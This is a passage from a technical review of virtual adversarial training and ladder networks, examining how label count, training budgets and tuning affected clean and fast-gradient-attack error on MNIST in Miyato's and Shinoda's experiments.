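With more than two classes, the two directions match only approximately. An approximation by Zhang and colleagues implies that the match should be close when two classes share nearly all the probability and one of them is the correct class. H is then nearly a multiple of a single outer product, built from the gradient of the margin between those two classes, and the fast-gradient step follows the same gradient. If the correct class ranks third, with a much lower probability than the other two, the directions can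 differ.

*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) used the same eigenvector to construct a one-step attack, and *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (2019) proposed reducing its eigenvalue as a defence.

The sign of the step matters more than the second-order formula suggests. Suppose that class 1 has a probability of 0.99 and that ε‖w‖₂ = 6. A step in one direction lowers the probability to 0.20, reversing the decision, with a divergence of 1.55. The opposite step raises the probability to 0.99997, with a divergence of 0.05. The second-order formula gives 0.18 for both. In the logistic case, the random vector d determines the sign, so VAT takes the step with the smaller divergence half the time. Over many updates, the average penalty is about half the maximum that VAT is defined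 to use. Zhao and colleagues solved this problem for their attack by reversing the step whenever it failed to increase the loss for the correct label. Most of VAT's images have no label, but it could compare the divergences on the two sides with another forward pass.

### Confident predictions

In 2015, Miyato and colleagues derived the second-order penalty for logistic regression, ½ε²p(1 − p)‖w‖₂². The factor p(1 − p) is largest at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5. Unlabelled images near the boundary therefore contribute most, so the penalty pushes the boundary out of clusters. Miyato and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. After ten updates the boundary still ran through the data, but it later moved into empty space, and points in the same cluster received the same prediction. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*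 (2019) also uses the cluster assumption to explain VAT's success with few labels.

Far from the boundary, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero whether the prediction is right or wrong. When labels are used, an L2 fast-gradient step raises the loss by ε(1 − p)‖w‖₂ to first order, where p is now the probability of the correct class. Far from the boundary, the factor 1 − p is close to zero only if the prediction is right. The table compares the factors that depend on p.

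| Probability of the correct class | Factor with labels, 1 − p | Factor in VAT, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The two factors are almost equal for confident correct predictions, but for confident mistakes the factor with labels is close to its maximum and the VAT factor is close to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that the penalty in adversarial logistic regression can disappear once the model classifies its training examples with a good margin. In VAT, the penalty can also disappear when the model misclassifies an example by a large margin. This should matter most when labels are scarce, because more of the predictions on unlabelled examples are then wrong.

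A confident correct prediction can also be a problem, because the input may still be close to the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues propose the largest eigenvalue of H as a measure of robustness, and interpret high confidence as a sign of a stable region. But doubling all the scores a classifier uses to compute its final probabilities does not move the boundary, yet for a two-class model with a score of 5, it reduces the eigenvalue by a factor of about 37. A network can lower the second-order penalty this way without becoming any harder to attack.

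This weakness is less severe in VAT than in the formula, because VAT uses the second-order expansion only to choose a direction and then computes the actual divergence at distance ε. In the example with a probability of 0.99, the harmful step crosses the boundary, so it produces a divergence of 1.55 rather than 0.18. A confident prediction avoids the penalty only if the boundary is well beyond the training budget. Fading therefore matters mainly when the attacker's budget is larger than the one used in training.

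For SVHN and CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues also tried adding a cost that penalizes uncertain predictions on all images. It reduced clean error from 5.77% to 4.28% on SVHN with 1,000 labels, and from 14.18% to 13.15% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000. They did not report its effect on robustness, and the argument above does not show that it helps.

### Random perturbations as a control

To test whether searching for an adversarial direction helped, Miyato and colleagues trained networks with the same cost but no power iteration, so r was a random vector of length ε. They called this random perturbation training. The table gives error rates on clean examples.

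| Dataset and labels | Random perturbations | VAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST, all | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| CIFAR-10, all | 6.30% | 5.81% |

VAT did better than random perturbations in every comparison. The gap was by far the largest on MNIST with 100 labels, where random perturbations led to five times as many errors. With 1,000 labels, the gap on MNIST was smaller than the random method's standard deviation, which was 0.54 percentage points over three runs.

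Tuning may explain part of the gap between VAT and random perturbations at 100 labels. A random perturbation changes a linear score much less than a worst-case one of the same size, so it needs a larger ε to have a comparable effect. For MNIST with all labels, Miyato and colleagues searched values of ε up to 50 for random perturbations and up to 5 for VAT. For the tests with few labels, they gave only one range, up to 10. If they used that range for both methods, it may have limited the results for random perturbations.

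They considered two explanations for VAT's advantage over random perturbations. Random directions may make the training updates noisier, and VAT penalises the most sensitive direction instead of the average one. On MNIST with all labels, the relative noise in the penalty's gradient was up to three times as high with random perturbations. Noise falls with the square root of the number of samples, so they averaged over nine random vectors per update, which should cancel the difference. They also gave the random penalty its best weight, 7 instead of 1. VAT still had the lower error, so noisy updates cannot be the whole explanation. The second explanation presumably accounts for the rest.

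The ladder network uses only random noise, yet its clean errors with 100 and 1,000 labels were lower than VAT's, so low clean error does not require a search for worst-case perturbations. If VAT has a distinctive advantage on MNIST, it is more likely to be in robustness than in clean accuracy.

VAT's gain in clean error shrinks as labels are added. In the 2015 experiments on MNIST, Miyato and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network trained on the labelled images alone:

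| Labels | Ordinary network | VAT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.98% | 2.33% |
| 600 | 9.16% | 1.39% |
| 1,000 | 7.25% | 1.36% |
| 3,000 | 4.32% | 1.25% |

With 100 labels, the ordinary network made over nine times as many errors as VAT, but with 3,000 it made only about three and a half times as many. VAT's error with 100 labels later fell from 2.33% to 1.36%, but the later network was deeper and had noise added to its hidden layers, so the improvement is not evidence of a better cost function. In both years, the researchers used 1,000 labelled validation images to choose ε, ten times the number of labels in the smallest training set.

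*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) independently confirmed the benefit of VAT on colour photographs. It reimplemented several methods with a common network and training procedure. VAT reduced clean error from 20.26% to 13.86% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and from 12.83% to 5.63% on SVHN with 1,000.

### The training budget

Miyato and colleagues chose ε to minimise clean error, and that value may not be the best for robustness. In 2015 they searched values of 0.2 to 0.4 for MNIST with 100 labels, but 1.5 to 2.5 with 600 or more. A large ε spreads wrong predictions further, and a classifier trained with few labels makes more of them, which may explain the difference. There is less reason to expect a network trained only on changes of length 0.4 to withstand large attacks than one trained on changes of length 2.

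With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 training budget of 2 is nearly seven times the length of an L2 attack with ε = 0.3, but only about a quarter of the L2 length of 8.4 that an unclipped L∞ attack with ε = 0.3 can reach. VAT in its original L2 form should therefore help more against the L2 attack. In *Virtual Adversarial Ladder Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Shinoda, Worrall and Brostow (2017) instead generated training perturbations under the L∞ norm, which is closer to the L∞ attack.

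On CIFAR-10, the budget with the best validation error produced almost unrecognisable images. Larger budgets worsened performance because the penalty then required the network to predict consistently on images that no longer looked natural.

### The robustness test of 2017

Miyato and colleagues tested robustness on CIFAR-10 by training one convolutional network with VAT and another without it. From each image they made two virtual adversarial examples, one against each network, and they tested both networks on both examples at a range of perturbation lengths. This was a sensible precaution, because a low error rate on examples made against the same network might have meant only that those examples were weak.

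The network trained with VAT made far fewer errors at perturbation lengths around 1, where the altered images were badly degraded but people could still recognise them. This held for examples made against either network. At lengths around 0.1 the changes were almost invisible. Miyato and colleagues published the error rates only as curves. They whitened the CIFAR-10 images for training, which removes correlations between pixels, so these lengths may not be comparable with perturbation sizes measured on raw pixels.

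At much larger perturbations, the VAT network instead abandoned its original answers more often than the other network. Miyato and colleagues considered this the more natural behaviour because the original object was no longer recognisable. That is reasonable, but the result of the comparison then depends on the perturbation size.

The experiment with nine random vectors per update is further evidence. On MNIST with all labels, the network trained with VAT was more robust to virtual adversarial perturbations than the one trained with random perturbations, even though the noise in their updates was similar. The direction of the perturbation therefore seems to affect robustness as well as clean error.

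Both results concern the kind of perturbation that VAT trains against, much as Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial training with the attack they had used in training. A virtual adversarial example may also be a weak attack. It maximises the change in the prediction, and in the two-class case a single power iteration makes the network more confident in its answer half the time. An FGM attack with the true label always increases the loss, at least to first order. Miyato and colleagues did not run that attack or a multi-step attack, which could have found errors that lie off the initial direction. They also did not say how many labels the two CIFAR-10 networks had, or vary the number. The test is good evidence that VAT makes a network less sensitive along the directions it penalises, but it does not show how much of this effect carries over to other attacks or depends on labels.

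## The 2017 test of both costs on handwritten digits

Shinoda, Worrall and Brostow (2017) trained VAT and the ladder network with three amounts of labelled data and attacked both under the same conditions, using fast-gradient steps in three norms. Their workshop paper grew out of Shinoda's master's thesis, which gives many more of the settings and error rates. They mainly wanted to improve clean accuracy with few labels by combining the two methods, and ran the attacks as an additional test.

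All the networks trained on MNIST, using the full 60,000 training images without labels and 50, 100 or 1,000 of them with labels, divided equally among the digits. Shinoda compared six methods: VAT, the ladder network and four hybrids of the two. For each method and label count, Shinoda attacked five networks with different labelled images and starting weights, 90 networks in all.

The attack was the fast gradient method from the CleverHans library, with ε = 0.3 under the L∞, L1 and L2 norms. The library's default budget was 0.3 for every norm, which may be why all three tests used it, even though 0.3 means something very different under each norm. CleverHans also clipped pixels to the permitted range only if the user asked it to. Shinoda does not mention clipping or say whether the attack used the true labels or the network's own predictions, which were the library's default.

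Every method used the same classifier, with five hidden layers of 1,000, 500, 250, 250 and 250 units, so differences in size cannot explain the results, but tuning might. Shinoda had time for only two rounds of an automated search, which judged settings by the error on 1,000 validation images after a tenth of the full training time. With 100 labels, Shinoda's ladder network had a clean error of 1.45%, while Rasmus and colleagues reported 1.06%. Shinoda's VAT had 2.14%, while Miyato and colleagues reported 1.36%. Shinoda warned that more thorough tuning could change the comparisons.

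### The four hybrids

All four hybrids keep the ladder network's clean pass and decoder and change only the noisy pass through the encoder. Two add VAT's cost, and the other two add VAT's perturbation as extra noise.

The ladder with virtual adversarial cost (LVAC) keeps the ladder's labelled and denoising costs and adds

α D[p(y|x̃), p(y|x̃ + r)],

where D is the KL divergence, x̃ is the noisy image and r is the most disruptive change within the training budget. Ordinary VAT starts from the clean image, whereas LVAC compares two noisy predictions. The layer-wise version, LVAC-LW, also perturbs the hidden activations. Its added cost is

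Σₗ αₗ D[p(y|z̃ₗ), p(y|z̃ₗ + rₗ)],

with a separate perturbation rₗ and budget for each layer l, starting with the image at layer 0.

The ladder with virtual adversarial noise (LVAN) has no such cost. Its encoder receives x + n + r, the image plus Gaussian noise plus a virtual adversarial perturbation, and its decoder has to remove both n and r. LVAN-LW adds both kinds of noise at every layer. Shinoda hoped adding the adversarial perturbation would make the denoising task more informative, because r points in a direction that matters to the classification, while most of n does not. Maroñas Molano and colleagues had already tried something similar, with fast-gradient noise based on the network's own predictions.

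The added cost penalises changed predictions on all 60,000 images. The added noise in LVAN directly affects class predictions only through the labelled cost, which the ladder computes on its noisy pass. For unlabelled images, LVAN trains the network to reconstruct the clean activations but doesn't explicitly require it to predict the same class before and after the perturbation.

The paper gives L∞ as the norm for measuring the training perturbation r, but the thesis gives L2. L2 is more plausible because the thesis lists VAT budgets of up to 5, which is a reasonable L2 length but, under L∞, would be five times the full range of a pixel.

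The hybrids were slower to train than VAT or the ladder. The median time for one pass through the data was 10 seconds for VAT, 16 for the ladder, 37 for LVAN and 65 for LVAC-LW. Shinoda also varied the number of power iterations used to find r from one to five, for VAT, LVAC and LVAN. The number of iterations had no clear effect on clean error, but these networks trained for only 25 passes and the results varied a lot between runs.

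The table gives the clean errors with standard deviations between runs, which the thesis calls standard errors but defines as sample standard deviations. Each average for 50 labels covers ten networks, and each of the others covers five.

| Labels | VAT | Ladder | LVAC | LVAC-LW | LVAN | LVAN-LW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.38% ± 2.92 | 1.86% ± 0.43 | 2.42% ± 1.05 | 4.08% ± 3.55 | 1.52% ± 0.20 | 1.42% ± 0.12 |
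| 100 | 2.14% ± 0.64 | 1.45% ± 0.36 | 1.65% ± 0.12 | 1.39% ± 0.06 | 1.30% ± 0.09 | 1.25% ± 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.11% ± 0.05 | 1.10% ± 0.05 | 1.28% ± 0.07 | 1.11% ± 0.12 | 1.48% ± 0.03 | 1.51% ± 0.06 |

The two hybrids with added noise had the lowest errors and varied little between runs with 50 or 100 labels, but they had the highest errors with 1,000 labels. The thesis gives LVAC-LW's error with 1,000 labels as 1.11% in its table but 1.48% in its discussion. The table is probably right, because the same networks averaged only 1.18% under the L1 attack.

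### The L∞ attack with 100 labels

Of the three attacks, only the L∞ attack was large enough to damage every method. With 100 labels, the results were as follows.

| Method | Clean error | Error under L∞, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 2.14% | 15.78% ± 1.38 |
| LVAC-LW | 1.39% | 31.26% ± 1.94 |
| LVAC | 1.65% | 48.22% ± 1.01 |
| Ladder | 1.45% | 58.31% ± 1.77 |
| LVAN-LW | 1.25% | 59.63% ± 2.14 |
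| LVAN | 1.30% | 60.35% ± 2.90 |

VAT had the highest error on clean images but by far the lowest under attack, where the ladder network made nearly four times as many mistakes as VAT. The theory roughly predicts this, because VAT trains against directions close to those of the attack, while the ladder network trains against random noise that typically changes a linear score much less than an L∞ step of this size.

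The hybrids support the same explanation. Adding the virtual adversarial cost to the ladder reduced its error on adversarial examples by 10 percentage points when applied at the image and by 27 when applied at every layer. Adding virtual adversarial noise, as LVAN and LVAN-LW do, made no clear difference. Shinoda argues that the training losses of these two models contain no penalty for changing the classification. That is slightly too strong, because the labelled cost does act on perturbed images, but with 100 labels it covers only one image in 600.

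None of the hybrids came close to VAT alone, but at 100 labels they also trained with much smaller image perturbations than VAT did, so we can't conclude that a denoising cost makes VAT less robust. The comparison between LVAC and LVAN is cleaner because at 100 labels they had the same budget for r and the same denoising weights, and differed in whether r entered as a cost or as noise.

### The L1 and L2 attacks

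Under the L1 attack, most of the errors were close to the clean ones:

| Labels | VAT | Ladder | LVAC | LVAC-LW | LVAN | LVAN-LW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.52% ± 7.59 | 25.79% ± 5.39 | 2.88% ± 1.79 | 4.91% ± 3.74 | 1.83% ± 0.36 | 1.60% ± 0.24 |
| 100 | 2.99% ± 1.59 | 1.55% ± 0.44 | 1.72% ± 0.12 | 1.44% ± 0.06 | 1.38% ± 0.08 | 1.33% ± 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.41% ± 0.21 | 1.52% ± 0.10 | 1.38% ± 0.07 | 1.18% ± 0.15 | 1.60% ± 0.13 | 1.66% ± 0.10 |

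The L2 attack did somewhat more damage:

| Labels | VAT | Ladder | LVAC | LVAC-LW | LVAN | LVAN-LW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.91% ± 7.54 | 68.60% ± 6.51 | 3.33% ± 1.82 | 4.05% ± 3.70 | 2.46% ± 0.39 | 2.41% ± 0.30 |
| 100 | 3.47% ± 1.68 | 2.31% ± 0.41 | 2.16% ± 0.14 | 1.93% ± 0.11 | 1.95% ± 0.22 | 1.89% ± 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.58% ± 0.23 | 2.31% ± 0.22 | 1.78% ± 0.17 | 1.58% ± 0.09 | 2.20% ± 0.05 | 2.28% ± 0.20 |

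These errors are so low because the attack budgets are small. If the gradient has the same size at every pixel, an L2 budget of 0.3 changes each pixel by less than 3 of 256 grey levels, and an L1 budget of 0.3 changes each by about a tenth of a level. Real gradients are uneven, so some pixels change more, but the total change is still slight. With 100 labels, the L1 attack added between 5 and 10 errors per 10,000 test images for the ladder and the hybrids, and 85 for VAT.

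Because the attack is this weak, error under it mostly reflects clean accuracy. With 100 labels, the six methods rank in the same order under L1 as on clean images. Shinoda was surprised that LVAN and LVAN-LW, which have no virtual adversarial cost, did better than LVAC and LVAC-LW with few labels, and suggested that the noise-based networks were more stable. Their lower clean error can explain most of this advantage. At 100 labels, the L2 attack added 0.65 percentage points to LVAN's error and 0.51 to LVAC's, so LVAC was if anything slightly more resistant.

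The increase in error under attack is more informative than the total error, and with 1,000 labels it differs between the methods. The L2 attack added 0.50 points for LVAC and 0.47 for LVAC-LW, compared with 0.72 for LVAN, 0.77 for LVAN-LW and 1.21 for the ladder. The virtual adversarial cost seems to have helped here too, and the noise versions also did better than the ladder.

VAT alone doesn't fit this pattern. With 1,000 labels, its clean error was the same as the ladder's, but the L1 attack added 1.30 points to VAT's error and only 0.42 to the ladder's. VAT was therefore the least robust method against the smallest attack, although it was the most robust against the large one. It may leave most images far from the decision boundary and a small group very close to it, so that a tiny step changes the predictions for the close group and even a large step changes relatively few of the others.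 Checking this would require results for individual images, which Shinoda did not publish.

### The headline result with 50 labels

In their abstract, Shinoda and colleagues highlight the L2 attack on networks trained with 50 labels, where LVAN-LW had an error of 2.4%, VAT 9.9% and the ladder 68.6%. A results table in the same paper lists these figures under L1, but the thesis, like the abstract, lists them under L2.

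The step sizes suggest that L2 is correct. For any norm other than L∞, Shinoda describes the attack as ε times the gradient divided by its norm. Sharma and Carlini (2017) use the same rule for both L1 and L2 in *ifgm.py*, an attack program adapted from CleverHans. Under this rule, the two steps point in the same direction, but the L1 step is shorter because a gradient's L1 norm is never smaller than its L2 norm. The L2 attack should therefore usually cause more errors. With the thesis's norm labels, it does so in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception is LVAC-LW with 50 labelled examples, where the difference of 0.86 points is small beside standard deviations of 3.7. If the norm labels were swapped, the shorter step would have caused more errors almost every time. The argument would also hold for the optimal L1 step, because its predicted rise in loss is also smaller than that of the L2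 step.

The ladder network's 68.6% error is harder to explain once the norm is known. The L∞ attack on the same networks caused an error of only 53.6%, although its step can be up to 28 times as long. The 15-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, given standard deviations of about 6 points over five networks.

The best possible attacks would cause at least as much error under L∞ as under L2. A change with a Euclidean length of at most 0.3 alters no pixel by more than 0.3, so the L∞ budget allows every change that the L2 budget allows. An ideal L∞ attacker could therefore reuse the L2 examples and cause at least 68.6% error. If both figures are accurate, the sign step missed many adversarial examples within its budget, and 53.6% underestimates the ladder's vulnerability.

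When the number of labels rose from 50 to 100, the ladder's error fell from 68.6% to 2.3% under L2 and from 25.8% to 1.6% under L1. Its clean error fell only from 1.86% to 1.45%, and its L∞ error did not fall. The training settings were similar, with a pixel reconstruction weight of 1,504 for 50 labels and 1,966 for 100. The Gaussian noise was the same, and on a linear model it would typically change the score about as much as the L2 attack does. It is hard to see why a network trained on such noise with 50 labels would misclassify two thirds of the test images after such a small step.

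Several possible causes can be inferred from the numbers, though Shinoda and colleagues did not test them. The loss may curve so sharply that the long L∞ step passes through a region of wrong answers and ends where the answer is right again. Gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are unreliable for attacks, could also have sent the sign step in a poor direction. Either would explain why the L∞ error is too low, but not why a step of length 0.3 did so much damage with 50 labels and so little with 100.

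A software fault could explain both. When a network is extremely confident, its gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the L∞ attack leaves the image unchanged. The L1 and L2 attacks divide zero by zero, which gives an undefined image, and the program would probably count most of these as errors. The code by Sharma and Carlini has no protection against this, but a later attack in CleverHans and the code by IRT SystemX both keep the divisor above zero with a constant of 10⁻¹².

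Such a fault might explain the difference between L1 and L2. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, squaring a number below about 10⁻²³ gives zero. The L2 norm requires squaring and the L1 norm does not, so the L2 attack would break down on more images. The fault would also fit VAT's puzzling results under the two smaller attacks, since its errors were nearly the same under both.

This explanation is doubtful, however. For it to hold, the ladder must have been extraordinarily confident on most test images when trained with 50 labels but not with 100, and the hybrids must have mostly avoided the problem. Shinoda does not report any undefined values, and the version of CleverHans used in the tests may have had its own protection. The published results don't show which explanation is right. Counting undefined pixels in the attacked images would test for the fault, and measuring error at a range of ε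 would show whether the longer steps overshot.

Whatever the cause, the contrast between 2.4% and 68.6% is weak evidence that LVAN-LW is robust. Its clean error was already 1.4%, so the attack added about one percentage point, much as it did for LVAN. With 100 labels, LVAN-LW and the ladder differed by only 0.4 points under L2, and both misclassified nearly 60% of images under L∞. The comparison with VAT is also weaker evidence than it looks. With 50 labels, VAT's error averaged 9.9% under attack, but it was already 5.4% on clean images. The standard deviation of 7.5 points suggests that one or two bad runs out of five contributed much of the difference.

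### The missing comparison

Shinoda and colleagues did not attack a network trained on the labelled images alone. They compared only methods that use unlabelled data, so their test cannot measure how much that data helped. The ladder network's error of 58.3% under L∞ with 100 labels might be a large improvement on an ordinary network, or no improvement.

Rasmus and colleagues trained a network with the same layer sizes as VAT's on 100 labels without a denoising cost, and it misclassified 21.7% of clean images. An attack would normally have raised that figure, so it is a rough lower limit on the network's error under attack. VAT's error under the L∞ attack was 15.8%, so the unlabelled images almost certainly reduced the total number of errors under attack. This may be mostly because VAT classifies far more clean images correctly, so the comparison does not show that VAT made correct answers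 harder for an attack to change. With 1,000 labels, the comparison no longer shows a reduction in total errors, because the labels-only network's clean error of 5.7% is below VAT's attacked error of 10.6%.

In fast-gradient tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST images at a slightly smaller L∞ budget of 0.25, a much worse result than either VAT or the ladder gave here. However, that network had a different design and used all the labels. Batch normalisation, the activation function or noise in the hidden layers could each account for part of the difference. A labels-only version of Shinoda's own classifier, attacked in the same way, would have removed these doubts, and it would have been the quickest of all the networks to train.

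The test also used only one dataset and one attack size. Shinoda noted that the size could strongly affect how the methods compare, and the results support this, since VAT ranked first under L∞ and last under L1 and L2 at 100 labels. Shinoda had planned to include SVHN and CIFAR-10 but ran out of time. VAT clearly ranked above the ladder under L∞ for these networks and this one-step attack, but the ranking may not hold for other images or multi-step attacks.

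## What more labels changed in the 2017 test

The L1 and L2 attacks were too weak to show much about the effect of labels, so most of the evidence comes from the L∞ attack with ε = 0.3. The table gives the error rates from Shinoda's thesis for that attack, with standard deviations over five networks.

| Labels | VAT | Ladder | LVAC | LVAC-LW | LVAN | LVAN-LW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.34% ± 5.25 | 53.59% ± 6.04 | 49.03% ± 2.07 | 34.04% ± 6.01 | 59.30% ± 4.62 | 55.52% ± 2.49 |
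| 100 | 15.78% ± 1.38 | 58.31% ± 1.77 | 48.22% ± 1.01 | 31.26% ± 1.94 | 60.35% ± 2.90 | 59.63% ± 2.14 |
| 1,000 | 10.62% ± 0.40 | 53.24% ± 1.71 | 36.03% ± 1.26 | 27.32% ± 3.37 | 39.53% ± 1.13 | 42.85% ± 2.18 |

Shinoda and colleagues concluded that VAT and all four hybrids improved with more labels, while the ladder did not improve substantially. This fairly describes the overall change from 50 labels to 1,000. VAT improved from 50 to 100 labels and again from 100 to 1,000, but the hybrids improved mainly in the second step, and the two with added noise did slightly worse with 100 labels than with 50.

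Between 100 and 1,000 labels, the ladder's error fell by 5.1 points and VAT's by 5.2. The absolute difference in how much they improved therefore comes entirely from the networks trained with 50 labels, where both methods had standard deviations above 5 points. The relative improvements from 100 to 1,000 labels still differed, with VAT's error falling by about a third and the ladder's by less than a tenth.

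### Clean error and excess error

Some of the fall in attacked error may reflect better clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) provides a way to separate this out, by splitting the error under the worst possible attack into the clean error and the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for the attack to succeed. The excess error, which is attacked error minus clean error, estimates that share.

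When the number of labels rose from 50 to 1,000, VAT's attacked error fell by 11.7 points. More than a third of that drop, 4.3 points, came from lower error on clean images. The rest came from excess error, which fell from 17.0 to 9.5 points. The table gives each method's excess error in percentage points.

| Method | 50 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 16.96 | 13.64 | 9.51 |
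| Ladder | 51.73 | 56.86 | 52.14 |
| LVAC | 46.61 | 46.57 | 34.75 |
| LVAC-LW | 29.96 | 29.87 | 26.21 |
| LVAN | 57.78 | 59.05 | 38.05 |
| LVAN-LW | 54.10 | 58.38 | 41.34 |

The ladder's clean error was always below 2%, so subtracting it changes little. Its excess error was almost the same with the most labels as with the fewest. LVAC's excess error was the same with 50 and 100 labels, then fell by 11.8 points with more labels. For LVAC-LW, nearly all of the apparent improvement from 50 to 100 labels was in clean error.

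Excess error is the share of predictions the attack changed from right to wrong, minus the share it changed from wrong to right. It only approximates the first share, because the attack may also have corrected some wrong predictions, especially if it used the default labels in CleverHans. For VAT, the first share must lie between 17.0% and 22.3% with 50 labels and between 9.5% and 10.6% with 1,000, so it was at least 6.3 points lower with more labels.

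These bounds use the published averages as they stand, but at 50 labels the clean average covers ten networks and the attacked average only five. VAT's clean error varied so much between runs that an average over five could easily differ from an average over ten by a percentage point. The mismatch hardly matters for the ladder, whose clean error was much more stable.

### Training budgets that changed with the labels

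Shinoda tuned the methods separately at each label count, so the settings changed along with the number of labels. The most important change was in the training budget, the largest L2 change that a method could make to an image during training. The ladder has no such budget.

| Method | 50 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| LVAC, LVAN and LVAN-LW | 0.0733 | 0.0731 | 2.5206 |
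| LVAC-LW | 1.0 | 0.0731 | 2.5206 |

For LVAC and LVAN, the budget hardly changed between 50 and 100 labels and then rose 34-fold, at the same point that their attacked error fell. In Miyato and colleagues' small-budget approximation, the strength of the virtual adversarial cost grows with the square of the budget, so the strength of LVAC's cost would have increased about 1,200 times. The approximation is unreliable for a budget as large as 2.5, but the increase was clearly very large.

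With 50 or 100 labels, LVAN's adversarial perturbation could move a linear score only about a quarter as far as the ladder network's Gaussian noise typically does. This made LVAN little more than an ordinary ladder network, so the two networks' similar error at 100 labels is poor evidence that virtual adversarial noise doesn't help. With 1,000 labels, the perturbation could move the score about eight times as far as the Gaussian noise, and LVAN's error under attack was 14 points lower than the ladder's.

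The ladder can serve as a rough control, because it had the same denoising weights as LVAC and LVAN at each label count. Between 100 and 1,000 labels, the label count and denoising weights changed in the same way for all three methods, but only the two hybrids also got a larger training budget. The ladder's excess error fell by 4.7 points, LVAC's by 11.8 and LVAN's by 21.0. The larger budget is the simplest explanation for the hybrids' additional 7 and 16 points. Virtual adversarial perturbations may also become more useful with more labels, because the predictions behind them are more often correct. But there was no sign of this between 50 and 100 labels, when the budget was constant and neither hybrid's excess error improved.

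LVAC-LW fits this explanation less well. Its image budget fell from 1.0 to 0.07 between 50 and 100 labels, but its excess error did not change. When the budget later rose to 2.52, the excess error fell by only 3.7 points. LVAC-LW also perturbs the hidden layers, and its budget for the first hidden layer moved in the opposite direction, from 0.10 to 0.48 and then to 0.014. The two changes may have partly cancelled out.

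The budgets may differ more by chance than because different label counts need different budgets. Values such as 0.0731 and 2.5206 recur to the last digit across several methods, which suggests that the searches drew their candidates from the same random sequence. There were only two rounds of search, so there were few candidates. The 1,000 validation images were also too few to separate good settings from slightly worse ones. At an error rate of 2%, an estimate from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* calculates, from a bound that makes no assumption about the error rate, that estimating error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 images. Shinoda also judged settings by clean error, so the search did not favour budgets that gave robustness.

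For these reasons, the hybrids' gain from labels is the least certain of the three findings. Their error under attack fell, but most of the drop was probably due to the budget.

The different budgets also make the methods harder to compare. With 50 and 100 labels, VAT's budget was about 68 times that of LVAC and LVAN, so its much lower error may partly reflect stronger training. With 1,000 labels, the budgets were almost equal, but VAT's error under attack was still only 10.6%, compared with 36.0% for LVAC. This is the study's fairest comparison of the two, and it suggests that some part of the ladder makes the virtual adversarial cost less effective. The cause may be the denoising cost, which had a weight of 3,883 on pixel reconstruction, compared with 1 for the virtual adversarial cost.

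### VAT's gain and the ladder's missing one

The step from 50 to 100 labels comes closest to testing the effect of labels alone, because VAT's budget was 5.0 in both cases. Error on adversarial examples fell by 6.6 points, but clean error fell by about half as much. The remaining 3.3 points are too few to be convincing, given a standard deviation of 5.3 among the networks with 50 labels.

Between 100 and 1,000 labels, VAT's results varied much less and its excess error fell by another 4.1 points, but the training budget was also halved. A larger training budget does not always give more protection, so we can't assume that halving it raised the error and hid part of the gain from labels. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) trained networks with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 brightness levels and attacked them all with a multi-step attack of 8 levels. The network trained at 4 was the most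 robust.

A budget of 5.0 may have been too large for VAT with so few labels. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues searched only values between 0.2 and 0.4 for 100 labels, and in 2017 their best value for MNIST with all labels was 2.0. Part of VAT's later improvement could therefore come from a better budget. More labels probably also made VAT more robust, because its error under attack fell both when the budget stayed the same and when it changed, but how much they contributed is unknown.

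The ladder network's average error under attack changed by only 0.3 points between 50 and 1,000 labels. The test used five networks at each label count, and their errors varied widely with 50 labels, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 7. The weight on pixel reconstruction also rose from 1,504 to 3,883, which could have hidden an effect of the labels.

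The ladder's L∞ error of 53.6% with 50 labels may also be too low, since its error was 68.6% under the smaller L2 attack. If so, more labels might have helped it, unless the L∞ errors at higher label counts are too low by just as much. The safest reading is that the ladder still misclassified more than half of the attacked images with 1,000 labels, whether or not the added labels helped.

### An experiment on labels alone

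The obvious remedy is to tune each method once and keep its settings fixed as the number of labels changes. *Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Time Series Classification* (2021) did this, tuning its models with 500 labels and reusing the settings for 50, 100, 250 and 1,000. But settings chosen at one label count may work badly at another, so a method could seem to gain from more labels only because its settings were wrong for small sets.

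A single fixed budget could also mislead because its effect may depend on the amount of labelled data. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, studied a linear classifier with fewer training examples than input dimensions, on data where only one input coordinate determines the class. They proved that if the attack targets that coordinate, a larger training budget always increases the error under attack. Training on the attack moves the examples closer together along the informative coordinate, so the classifier relies less on it and more on accidental differences between the few examples.

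Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with attacks that cover a 2 × 2 square of the image. Adversarial training increased the error under attack when the training set was small and reduced it when the set was large. These results may not carry over to VAT, because they concern adversarial training with labels and attacks that remove information about the class. They are still a good reason to test several budgets at every label count.

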